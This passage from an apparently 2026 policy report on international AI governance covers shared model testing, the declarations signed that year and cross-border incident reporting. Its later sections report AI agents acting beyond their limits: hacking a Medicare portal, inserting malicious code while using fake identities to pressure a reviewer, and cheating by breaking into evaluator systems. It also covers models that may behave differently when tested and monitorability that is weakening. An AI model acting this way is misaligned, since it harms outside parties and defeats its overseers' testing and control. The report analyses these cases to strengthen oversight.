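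According to Schwab and colleagues, Christoph's April article also warned that companies without clear guidance build compliance packages around their own reading of the law. Those packages become separate systems for each jurisdiction, which are expensive to merge later. If that is right, a rough standard in 2026 could be worth much more than a good one in 2028.

The harder problem is that most evaluation institutes can test a model but have no authority to act on the result. In the United States, even the testing centre's access to models is uncertain. Tanner and colleagues report that the voluntary scheme in the White House's June executive order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the testing centre,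 only a consultative role. It is unclear whether the scheme will connect to the centre's evaluations, so the Americans who help write shared testing methods may not be the ones who see the models first.

Standards could also split in two. In July a Chinese government research academy launched its own initiative, inviting organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarks. Tanner and colleagues report that speakers in the discussion they summarise thought countries might divide over standards for AI agents.

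A recognition group could hardly work without shared methods, and a binding minimum would also need them if its members were to check one another. Technical bodies can develop these methods, but they cannot order a regulator to accept a report, so governments would still have to decide whether to adopt either arrangement.

### A crisis that crosses borders

Wilkinson and colleagues think governments will act only when they are frightened. In their view, rivalry between the United States and China, weak international institutions and disagreement over basic facts make binding co-ordination nearly impossible at present. A severe AI failure could change that temporarily. A visible shock draws attention and weakens the people who would normally block action. Officials or experts gain unusual authority and use whatever institutions and drafts already exist. New rules survive if enough powerful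 groups still want them once attention moves on.

The best evidence for this route is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, so governments gained little by blaming a rival. Economists understood roughly how the panic spread. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed, and governments turned an older forum into the Financial Stability Board. They also agreed on Basel III, a set of capital rules that China, the EU and the United States all follow and that national regulators enforce. Basel III is about as close as any field has come to a binding common minimum, but Wilkinson and colleagues note that it was a club product, because poorer countries had little say in the rules.

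COVID-19 did far more harm but led to much weaker rules. Officially reported deaths exceed 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million. Yet governments argued over the origin of the virus, competed for vaccines and distrusted one another's experts. The World Health Organization had no enforcement power. In the Pandemic Agreement that countries later adopted, critical guidance is missing or non-binding.

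The WannaCry attack of May 2017 falls in between. The malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The UK then reorganised its response to cyberattacks. Wilkinson and colleagues count this as a domestic success, but concede that the attack produced little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction. They also credit it with clarifying norms for how states should behave online, but they date those norms to 2015 in a footnote, so the attack at most reinforced them.

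The paper draws four conditions for lasting rules from these cases: a clear problem, harm that all major powers share, experts whom people already trust, and institutions that exist before the crisis. The list is sensible, but the paper chose its three crises for their contrasts and then inferred the conditions from them. Three cases cannot show which condition matters most, or whether a crisis that met all four would reliably produce an agreement.

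The summer of 2026 provided a small test of whether incidents bring regulators to common rules. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. By the end of November, governments and companies had signed several declarations, none of them binding. This outcome fits the Chatham House account, since the damage fell on a few organisations and no international body was in charge. It fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the incidents were not bad enough.

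Fear can also make regulators less willing to agree on common rules. Tanner and colleagues report that, since the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models, many US partners have wanted reassurance that they will keep their access to American AI. After a serious attack using a Chinese or American model, the two governments might find it easier to block each other's models than to write rules together.

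A crisis is still the only plausible route to the binding common minimum within a few years, mainly because it could change minds in Washington and Beijing at the same time. It would have to hurt both countries in a way that neither could blame on the other. Nobody can plan on such a crisis, and it might do more harm than the rules later prevented.

### What governments have signed so far

Diplomats produced a good deal of text in the autumn of 2026. The table compares four documents on testing, incident reporting and documentation.

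| Document | Signatories | Testing | Incident reporting | Documentation | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September) | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluation | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Transparent safety protocols | None |
| White House Joint Commitment (September) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Independent audits and internal monitoring | None in press accounts | Progress reports to a board committee | None |
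| Paris Declaration (November) | Nine governments and nine companies | Common evaluation framework | Value of aligned classification | Disclosure of abilities, limits and known risks | None |
| Manchester Compact (proposed for 2027) | Nobody yet | Independent checks | Disclosure of incidents | Disclosure of risks | Undecided |

The first document, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is the most ambitious. Its 22 signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. They ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. They also call on companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing", which is strange wording because only governments could make testing mandatory, and many of the signatories' countries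 have no such law.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign the September call. Seven weeks later, the UK, France and Japan did sign the Paris Declaration. Its text, on Government.nl, is softer on testing. Developers agree to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", consistent with existing practices. The softer wording may be why the three governments could accept it, although France was also the host. Germany, Spain, Australia and the European Commission signed the September call but not the November declaration, and only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both.

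The Paris text is more detailed than the September call. Its signatories plan a public repository for evaluation material such as test protocols and benchmarks. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Policymakers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also commit to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". A British regulator could use the word "recognized" to accept a Canadian standard, although the declaration does not require it to.

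The US government has kept to self-regulation. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the Joint Commitment has no enforcement mechanism and that President Trump, who opposes federal legislation on the subject, described it as "morally binding". Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Joint Commitment and the Paris Declaration, so two leading American developers have made promises to foreign governments that their own government has not joined. Google, Meta and xAI signed only the Joint Commitment.

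The British proposal is the newest and the vaguest. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a Manchester Compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, which makes it a better forum than the G7 for a binding minimum. But Britain has no frontier AI law to offer as a model, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026).

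China is building a separate institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese officials present it as a way to deepen co-operation on innovation, and Tanner and colleagues mention no duty on developers to test models or report incidents. Speakers at their July discussion noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and described the organisation as more about appearances than commitments. The speakers, who were anonymous, were mostly Western-oriented policy people, so Beijing's partners might well see it differently.

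Governments also want different things from these meetings. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A country that mainly wants computing power and trained staff may sign a safety declaration to stay on good terms with those who can supply them. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) finds that the AI summits still depend on the host's agenda and an ad hoc secretariat. Nobody is responsible for checking a year later whether governments have kept their promises.

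So far diplomacy has produced only common wording. A recognition group looks possible, because Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed in Paris and also belong to the network of testing institutes. The binding minimum would need both the United States and China. The July speakers expected little from the UN unless those two countries co-operated on something specific, such as responding to incidents with openly released models.

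Negotiators can still prepare for the politics to change. GCSP's *The essential convergence* (2026) describes a proposed global compact on extreme AI risks that its backers want in place before a major crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues give a precedent from environmental policy. American officials had fully drafted a plan to phase down HFCs, a family of refrigerant gases, years before enough countries would accept it, and the finished draft sped up the 2016 Kigali agreement. A Manchester Compact with thresholds, deadlines and a recognition clause might attract few signatures in 2027, but it would give governments something to adopt after a serious incident.

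## Would shared testing catch dangerous models before release?

Shared testing would probably catch many of the dangerous abilities a model shows when testers ask for them. It would be much worse at catching behaviour a model shows only outside the test. Even to test for abilities, regulators would first have to agree on many small details of how the tests are run, because government testers have already got noticeably different scores from the same model.

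### From Alder's model to a second regulator's decision

Suppose markets A and B have formed a recognition group, and Alder, the developer from the earlier examples, is about to release a new model. A's testing institute will test whether the model can carry out cyberattacks, and B's regulator will then decide whether to accept A's report. The closest thing to a shared procedure is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first best-practice guide from NAAIMES, the international network of government testing institutes. The guide is for outside evaluators and covers tests that software can grade.

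The testers first need access to the model. Alder could give them the version its customers will use, with filters that block dangerous requests, or a version with the filters switched off. The company hosting the model might also run a compressed copy that performs worse than the original. NAAIMES therefore wants evaluators to record the exact version, the host and the state of the safeguards, and to compare early results with the developer's published scores. A and B need to agree which version Alder must hand over, and Alder has to confirm it is releasing the same one.

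Next they choose the threat. "Cyber ability" is too vague, since a model that answers exam questions about security may be unable to break into a computer system. NAAIMES asks evaluators to define in advance the specific ability they are measuring and to list what they are leaving out. A and B need the same definition for each threat. According to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), members of the network have not agreed on whether evaluators should also explain how an ability could lead to real harm.

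The testers then pick the tasks. If every strong model scores near the maximum, the results cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a merely good one. If the tasks have leaked into Alder's training data, a high score may come from memorisation. Keeping the tasks private reduces that risk but makes it harder for B to check them. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a piece in which Canada's institute favours openness about methods but would withhold sensitive material on weapons and cyberattacks. So the two regulators need a common, version-numbered set of tasks and a secure way to share it.

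A model can score badly because it lacks an ability or because the testers prompted it badly. Testers therefore rewrite the instructions and give the model more time to reason, a process called elicitation. In doing so, they risk tuning the test to a few particular questions. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests splitting the questions into sets: two to five questions for a first look, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent that the testers leave untouched until the final score. The wording can differ between models, because a prompt that suits one may handicap another, but A and B need to standardise the effort, such as how much computing and expert time the testers use.

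Scoring looks like the easy part, but the same results can produce very different numbers. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, that is about 65 per cent. A could truthfully report either 10 or 65 per cent for Alder's model, but the higher figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying. A and B must therefore agree on the number of attempts and how to combine the results. Another AI model often grades answers that have no single correct form, so the regulators also need a common way to check its grades against those of human graders.

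After measuring what the model can do, ideally with its filters off, the testers switch the filters on and try to get past them. This shows how much of the ability an ordinary user could reach. A and B would have to agree on how skilled and persistent these mock attackers should be. The NAAIMES guide doesn't cover safeguard tests, AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of whether a model helps people more than an internet search would. Automated tests are a sensible place to begin, but the omitted tests and studies probably matter more to a decision about Alder's release. The network plans to work on agents next.

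The report has to give B enough information to judge the result, including the settings, the statistical uncertainty and any sign that the model cheated. Members of the network agree that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them. They have not agreed on how flexible a report template should be.

Finally, B compares the report with its own law. It has to check that A tested the version on sale in B, for a threat that B's law covers, and with enough effort. Then it looks at the margin of error. If B forbids a score above 50 per cent and A reports 47, plus or minus 5, the true score could be over the limit, so B may want to rerun some of the tasks. A recognition agreement therefore needs rules for borderline results and a list of grounds for refusal. The EU's Code of Practice is a starting point because it requires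 evaluations to be valid and reproducible. But NAAIMES leaves the interpretation of results out of its guide, so regulators would have to write most of the rules for this step themselves.

### Different scores from the same model

The network has tried joint testing three times. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, described a pilot in which American, British and Singaporean testers all ran the same model. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) covers the second exercise. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the third, which tested AI agents in two separate strands.

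| Exercise | Models tested | Languages | Settings | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Fourteen in one test | Three public benchmarks | Scores for one model differed by up to 9.4 points |
| Second | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Ten | Five kinds of harm, one reported run per language | Safeguards slightly weaker outside English |
| Third, fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed models | Nine | 156 tasks per language, one run each | Average pass rates of 46 and 23 per cent |
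| Third, cyberattacks | Two unnamed open models | Not a variable | 119 tasks, ten attempts each | Choice of benchmark mattered more than any setting |

The pilot is the clearest case of testers disagreeing. On a set of school maths problems, the American team scored Llama at 96.4 per cent, the British team at 94.8 and the Singaporean team at 89.9. All three used the same general method, and the American and Singaporean teams gave the model the same worked examples. After sharing their code and logs, the teams traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer and how long they let the model write. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2.

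On a reading test, the American team got a score of 82.7, Singapore got 77.5 and Britain got 73.3, and debugging did not close the gap. The Americans had written more detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, while the other two teams used basic instructions. If a regulator had set a limit at 80, only the American result would have breached it. The scores differed because the teams put different amounts of effort into drawing out the model's ability, not because any team made a mistake. A recognition group would therefore have to agree on effort as well as on tasks.

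These were public tests that the network thought were probably too easy for current models. The pilot still required weekly meetings between October and November 2024. For an unreleased model, Alder would also have to let testers from different governments share their logs.

In the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether safeguards hold in other languages. Both models stayed within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of their English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, they sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. Vij and colleagues report that both models have 20 to 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. That fits Gemma 2 but not the open version of Mistral Large, which has about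 123 billion, so either the size or the name is probably wrong. A regulator would want this resolved before accepting such a report.

The third exercise gave agents simulated tools and tasks involving fraud or private data. The larger model's pass rate ranged from about 33 to 57 per cent across languages, and the smaller one's from 14 to 35. These rates are hard to use for a release decision because an agent failed if it carried out a fraud, but also if it needlessly refused a harmless request. France's team concluded that a single pass rate across such different tasks is extremely difficult to interpret. With only 156 tasks, chance alone could also move a result of 46 per cent by about eight points either way.

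The AI judges disagreed with human graders more often than one would want in an official test. One disagreed on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. They were usually more lenient than the humans, though both were stricter in Mandarin. If jurisdiction A used an AI judge and jurisdiction B used human graders, the same model could pass in A and fail in B.

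More worryingly, Canada's team found that the models often completed a harmful task in English but only part of it in Farsi, because they struggled with the translated tools. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they improve, so a low danger score can reflect incompetence and may not last.

The cyber strand was more encouraging about standardisation. Changing the instructions, removing a tool or doubling the amount of text the models could process, from 2.5 million tokens (small chunks of text) to 5 million, made no significant difference. Regulators may therefore not need to agree on every detail of a test. Repeated attempts did matter, since about half the tasks on one benchmark had both successes and failures. Faults in the test machines also appeared in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's, which may have made both look less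 capable than they were.

Seah and colleagues also contradict themselves on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. In their analysis, Model E got worse at higher temperatures, but their summary of findings lists Model F as the one that declined. A second regulator who read only the summary would tune the wrong model. The exercises are good evidence that institutes can find and explain their differences when they work together, but weak evidence that one country's report is ready for another to accept, because none was designed to determine whether a model should be released.

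### Who gets in before release, and who can say no

A few government institutes already test models before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does so under agreements with five developers. According to CSIS, these agreements let it assess what a model can do and what that means for national security before the public gets access. UK AISI also works through voluntary agreements with the major labs, according to Country News' *OpenAI Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. Developers let UK AISI switch off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests.

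Neither body appears able to stop a release. UK AISI is a research organisation inside a government department, and Britain imposes no binding duty on model developers that the institute could enforce. CAISI's agreements and the June executive order are voluntary, and CSIS mentions no veto in either. The US government's block on foreign access to two Anthropic models relied on export controls, a separate power. If CAISI found something alarming in Alder's model, it could tell Alder and other parts of government, but Alder could still release it unless somebody else intervened.

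A company might show more to a technical partner it works with voluntarily than to an inspector who can compel access and fine it. But it can also end a voluntary arrangement when the results become inconvenient, and a recognition group could hardly rely on evidence that a company is free to withhold.

### Should outside testing be compulsory?

State legislators have wavered on whether to require developers to use an outside evaluator. California legislators added the requirement to their bill in July 2025 but removed it from the final text. New York's bill originally included the requirement, but it was removed after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. Both laws instead require developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept the requirement, and Michigan's pending bill still includes it.

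The EU ended up in between. The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them but lets them do it internally. The Code of Practice goes further and asks signatories to use outside evaluators, unless their model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they cannot find adequate experts. Companies objected that asking for outside evaluation exceeded what the Act requires. Yoshua Bengio argued that companies should not "grade their own homework".

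Bengio's objection seems right about incentives. Alder loses money if its model fails, and its own staff choose how hard to test it. The pilot showed that honest testers' results can differ by more than nine points depending only on how much effort they choose to make, so a developer could get a reassuring result without falsifying anything.

The practical objection is that there are few qualified evaluators, and requiring developers to use them could create queues. The EU's exception for when qualified evaluators can't be found avoids this, but it weakens the rule most when evaluators are scarcest. The exception for similar models saves repeated work on minor updates, but it gives a lot of power to whoever decides what counts as similar. If the developer decides, it is again partly checking its own work.

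*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's law into practice, defends a middle course in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The report acknowledges that California will need to get better at evaluation. Otherwise, the checking could amount to reading what companies choose to write.

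The dispute also affects whether one jurisdiction will accept another's test reports. Illinois law requires an outside evaluation, so Illinois would have little reason to accept a Californian report if the developer had tested its own model. Agreeing on who may run a test is therefore as important as agreeing on the test itself.

### What a test before release can miss

Testing catches some dangerous models, as the restricted release of Mythos and the extra safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 showed. The developers took those steps voluntarily. A shared test would give regulators in other countries the same warning and would also apply to less careful developers. The amount of protection depends on whether the model behaves the same way in the test as it does elsewhere.

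Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic found Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The suspicion was most common in the most important scenarios, such as those about resisting shutdown.

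A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would elsewhere. But a model capable of deception could appear harmless during the evaluation and act differently in use, a concern Apollo Research (2026) set out in May. More capable models should also be better at hiding the deception. NAAIMES warns that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it in writing, and that measuring this unstated awareness is an open research problem.

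This weakens some tests more than others. If Alder's model breaks into a simulated network, the testers know that it can, whether or not it believed the network was real. A failure to break in is weaker evidence, because the model might have held back. Tests of good behaviour are affected most. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used simulated scenarios to test whether models working as research assistants at an AI lab would sabotage safety research. They also examined whether the models could tell an evaluation from real use, since a clean result means little if they can.

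Evaluators could respond by reading a model's written reasoning and watching what it does, but that is also getting harder. UK AISI's pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

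Models also cheat on tests, which makes scores less reliable. In one cyber evaluation that UK AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems from an outside service. The institute treats the cheating it detects as a lower bound on the total.

The nineteen unsanctioned actions in July were more serious. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that testers ran one cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access and the developers' cyber filters off. In ten of those runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took seventeen of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and the institute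 has found no resulting harm.

The test revealed behaviour the institute had not anticipated, which could count as a success for testing, but it also created the danger. Some of the instructions misled the agent into treating the challenge as unsolvable within the rules, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. The agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs, so bad instructions are only part of the explanation. It is still unclear how often the same models would do this in ordinary use.

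The institute had no system built to watch the evaluation as it ran, so its general security monitoring raised the alarm. The institute stopped the runs within an hour, then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If A's institute had to stop for two months, B would either wait for the report or let Alder release without one. A shared protocol therefore needs rules for containing the model, and a backup tester.

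A test just before release also comes too late for some risks. Developers use new models internally, often for months, to write code and do research. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It has an interest in this proposal because it has been moving into that role itself, but its point about timing still holds. Regulators could require a test before Alder's staff start using a model widely, but they would then also have to assess Alder's internal controls, which are harder to standardise than a set of tasks.

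Other abilities appear after release. Alder might give the model new tools or train it further, and users might find better ways to prompt it. In the pilot, the American team got better performance from Llama than the British team did, without changing the model. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that control should depend less on a single test and more on staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. For A and B, that would mean putting an expiry date on the test report and requiring a new test after any major change. This works for a model that Alder hosts, because Alder can restrict or withdraw it. But if a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, nobody can recall the copies after a failed retest.

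## What would shared incident reporting add?

Shared incident reporting would help most with failures that are too rare or scattered for one country to recognise. It would also help when a developer finds that its model has done damage abroad and tells only its home regulator. It would do little about failures that nobody detects or that fall below the legal threshold for reporting. The best-known cases of 2026 had one or both of these problems.

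### From an event to a fix

Somebody has to notice that something went wrong before a report can do any good. The developer then decides whether the event counts as a serious incident. If it does, the developer files a report, and the regulator passes it to others who need it. Analysts compare it with other reports and look for a cause. Finally, somebody fixes the model, its safeguards or the system it damaged.

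The breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 shows how slow these steps can be. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

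Nobody noticed for weeks that an OpenAI agent had got into a Medicare portal in June. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, but the company took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give agencies a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

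OpenAI sent its warning on 10 September to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, took until 15 September to confirm that the portal had a vulnerability. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI said in its notice that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

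A later review by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, not for an incident of this kind. A strict deadline for OpenAI would not have fixed those procedures.

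The best argument for sharing reports may be how OpenAI found the breach. The Hugging Face incident in July prompted the company to search its old logs for other failures, and it found this one, which had been there for weeks. Other developers could run the same kind of search if they learned promptly how a rival's agent had got out, but for now they depend on what the rival chooses to publish.

### Triggers and deadlines

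Three sets of rules now give frontier developers a deadline for reporting incidents. The table takes the EU deadlines from the Code of Practice, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the New York deadlines from the final amendment to the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, and the Californian deadlines from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

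| Rules | Event | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Developer learns its model was involved |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | Same |
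| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovery |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovery |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred |
| New York, from January 2027 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovery |

The EU gives a developer ten days to report a death but only two to report a damaged power grid, presumably because the drafters set the shortest deadlines for events that can spread while people wait. The first report covers dates, harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the response so far, but the developer can file it before it understands what happened and mark what it doesn't yet know. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with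 a root cause analysis within 60 days after that.

New York's 72-hour deadline also makes it harder for developers to wait for a finished investigation, because it starts running once they have enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* highlights the deadline as a marked departure from California's law.

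The different deadlines matter less than they appear to. If Alder grows large enough for all three regimes to cover it, its lawyers will probably write one report within 72 hours, the shortest deadline, and send it to all three regulators. The regulators would then have a common deadline in practice without negotiating one.

Definitions are harder to reconcile. Schwab and colleagues summarise a 2026 comparison by Gomez and colleagues, which found that California's law and the EU's AI Act use different harm categories. EU law has no exact equivalent of the two terms on which California's duties rest, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident".

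New York's definition of a critical safety incident, which closely follows California's, has four parts:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

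Suppose Alder's model gives someone dangerous medical advice and the person dies. Alder would have ten days to report the death in the EU. It would probably have nothing to report in California or New York, because one death is far below the catastrophic threshold and nobody lost control of the model. Suppose instead that the model secretly disables Alder's monitoring but harms nobody. New York could require a report if the deception showed enough added risk, while the EU's four tiers all require some kind of harm or breach. A regulator that pooled reports from both places would be counting different things, and it couldn't conclude from a lack of reports in one place that nothing had happened there.

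### The Medicare breach under each set of rules

If OpenAI became aware of the breach on 12 August, the EU's five-day tier would have required a report by 17 August. The tier covers cyberattacks, and the Code applies throughout a model's life, including to versions with few or no safeguards. But OpenAI could have argued that a breach with no sign of stolen personal data was not "serious". It could also have pointed out that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident overrides the Code's wording, and that the Act's list of harms does not include cybersecurity breaches as a separate item. Even if OpenAI had reported promptly, the report would have gone to EU officials, and the Code would not have required them to tell the Australian government.

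California's law would very likely not have covered the breach. Nobody died or was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and as far as is known, the agent did not deceive OpenAI when it broke into somebody else's computer. State officials had already decided that the Hugging Face breach, which was at least as serious, fell below their threshold. New York's law was not yet in force, and its similar definition would probably have excluded the breach too, in which case its 72-hour deadline would not have applied.

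Australia had no reporting duty for AI developers, which is common. Half the jurisdictions in the study by Schwab and colleagues have no provision of their own on serious incidents. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with a time limit, including for AI systems that misbehave without causing a cyber incident. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), but this did not create a reporting duty. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that the government plans to go further, and Information Age expects AI safety legislation in 2027.

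A working exchange of reports between regulators would have helped, though less than people angry about the delay might expect. If Brussels had received a report on 17 August and forwarded it the same day, Australia would have learned of the breach 24 days earlier and could have closed the hole in its portal before anyone else found it. But this would not have shortened the 54 days between the breach and OpenAI's record of it, because every deadline in the table starts when the developer discovers or suspects something.

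Only better monitoring by developers would have shortened the delay. A shared rule could require developers to keep logs of what their agents do on outside systems and review them within a set period. This would be more work than filling in a reporting form, but in this incident it would have saved more time than any of the reporting deadlines.

### A common form and a voluntary pilot

Regulators can make reports comparable without agreeing on when a developer must file one. The OECD's 2025 paper *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, including dates, the type and severity of the harm, the people affected, the economic sector, the data, the model, and the task the system was performing. Most of the criteria are optional, and each country can keep its own law on who must report.

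That flexibility makes the framework easy to adopt, but two regulators could use the same 29 headings and still receive reports on entirely different events, as the medical advice example shows. Reporters can also leave out most of the technical detail that an analyst needs. To tell whether two incidents have a common cause, an analyst may need to know which tools an agent had or which safeguard failed, and a form that records only the harm and the industry omits this information.

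The European Commission published its own template for incidents involving the largest models in November 2025, as MLex (2025) reported. The template supports the Code, which asks for more than the OECD's basic facts. Developers must describe the inputs that led to the incident, any safeguard that failed or was bypassed, and related patterns in their monitoring data. A recognition group could use the OECD's headings for every report and add the EU's technical questions for frontier models. It would also need a forwarding rule, such as requiring the regulator that first receives a report to send it to every affected member within a day.

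The most practical recent proposal is a voluntary pilot that Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested at an online leaders' meeting on 28 October (EconoTimes, *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports*, 2026). Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and which details to record. They would then look for secure ways to collect and exchange reports, and find out what goes wrong before deciding whether to build anything larger.

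Wong's pilot would collect reports from governments, businesses and other users of AI as well as developers. This makes sense because a hospital may notice a failure that never reaches the developer's engineers. The pilot would also include near misses and events that no existing law covers. It should be easier to agree on than a treaty, since countries can choose whether to take part.

But the pilot does not exist yet. Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, promised expert talks without giving a timetable or saying that anyone had accepted the proposal. The Paris Declaration, signed twelve days later, did not create a reporting scheme either. A voluntary scheme would also attract the most careful organisations first, and they probably don't have the most to report.

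### How much pooling could help

Imagine ten countries that each collect their own reports. Analysts raise an alert when they see two reports of the same kind of failure in one quarter, and each country can expect an average of 0.4 such reports per quarter. If the reports arrive independently, the chance that a regulator expecting $\lambda$ reports receives at least two is

$$P(N \geq 2) = 1 - e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda).$$

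For a single country, $\lambda = 0.4$ and the chance of an alert is about 6 per cent. The chance that at least one of the ten countries raises an alert is $1-(1-0.0616)^{10}$, or 47 per cent, but the others may not hear of it. If all ten pool their reports, $\lambda = 4$ and the chance of an alert rises to 91 per cent. If only five countries report, $\lambda = 2$ and the chance is 59 per cent.

Pooling also brings together reports that look alike but are unrelated. Suppose each country receives an average of 0.1 of these misleading reports per quarter. The table shows how both kinds of alert change as analysts require more evidence.

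| Arrangement | Chance of an alert when the failure is real | Chance of a false alarm when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate regulators, alert at two reports | 47% | 5% |
| Pooled, alert at two reports | 91% | 26% |
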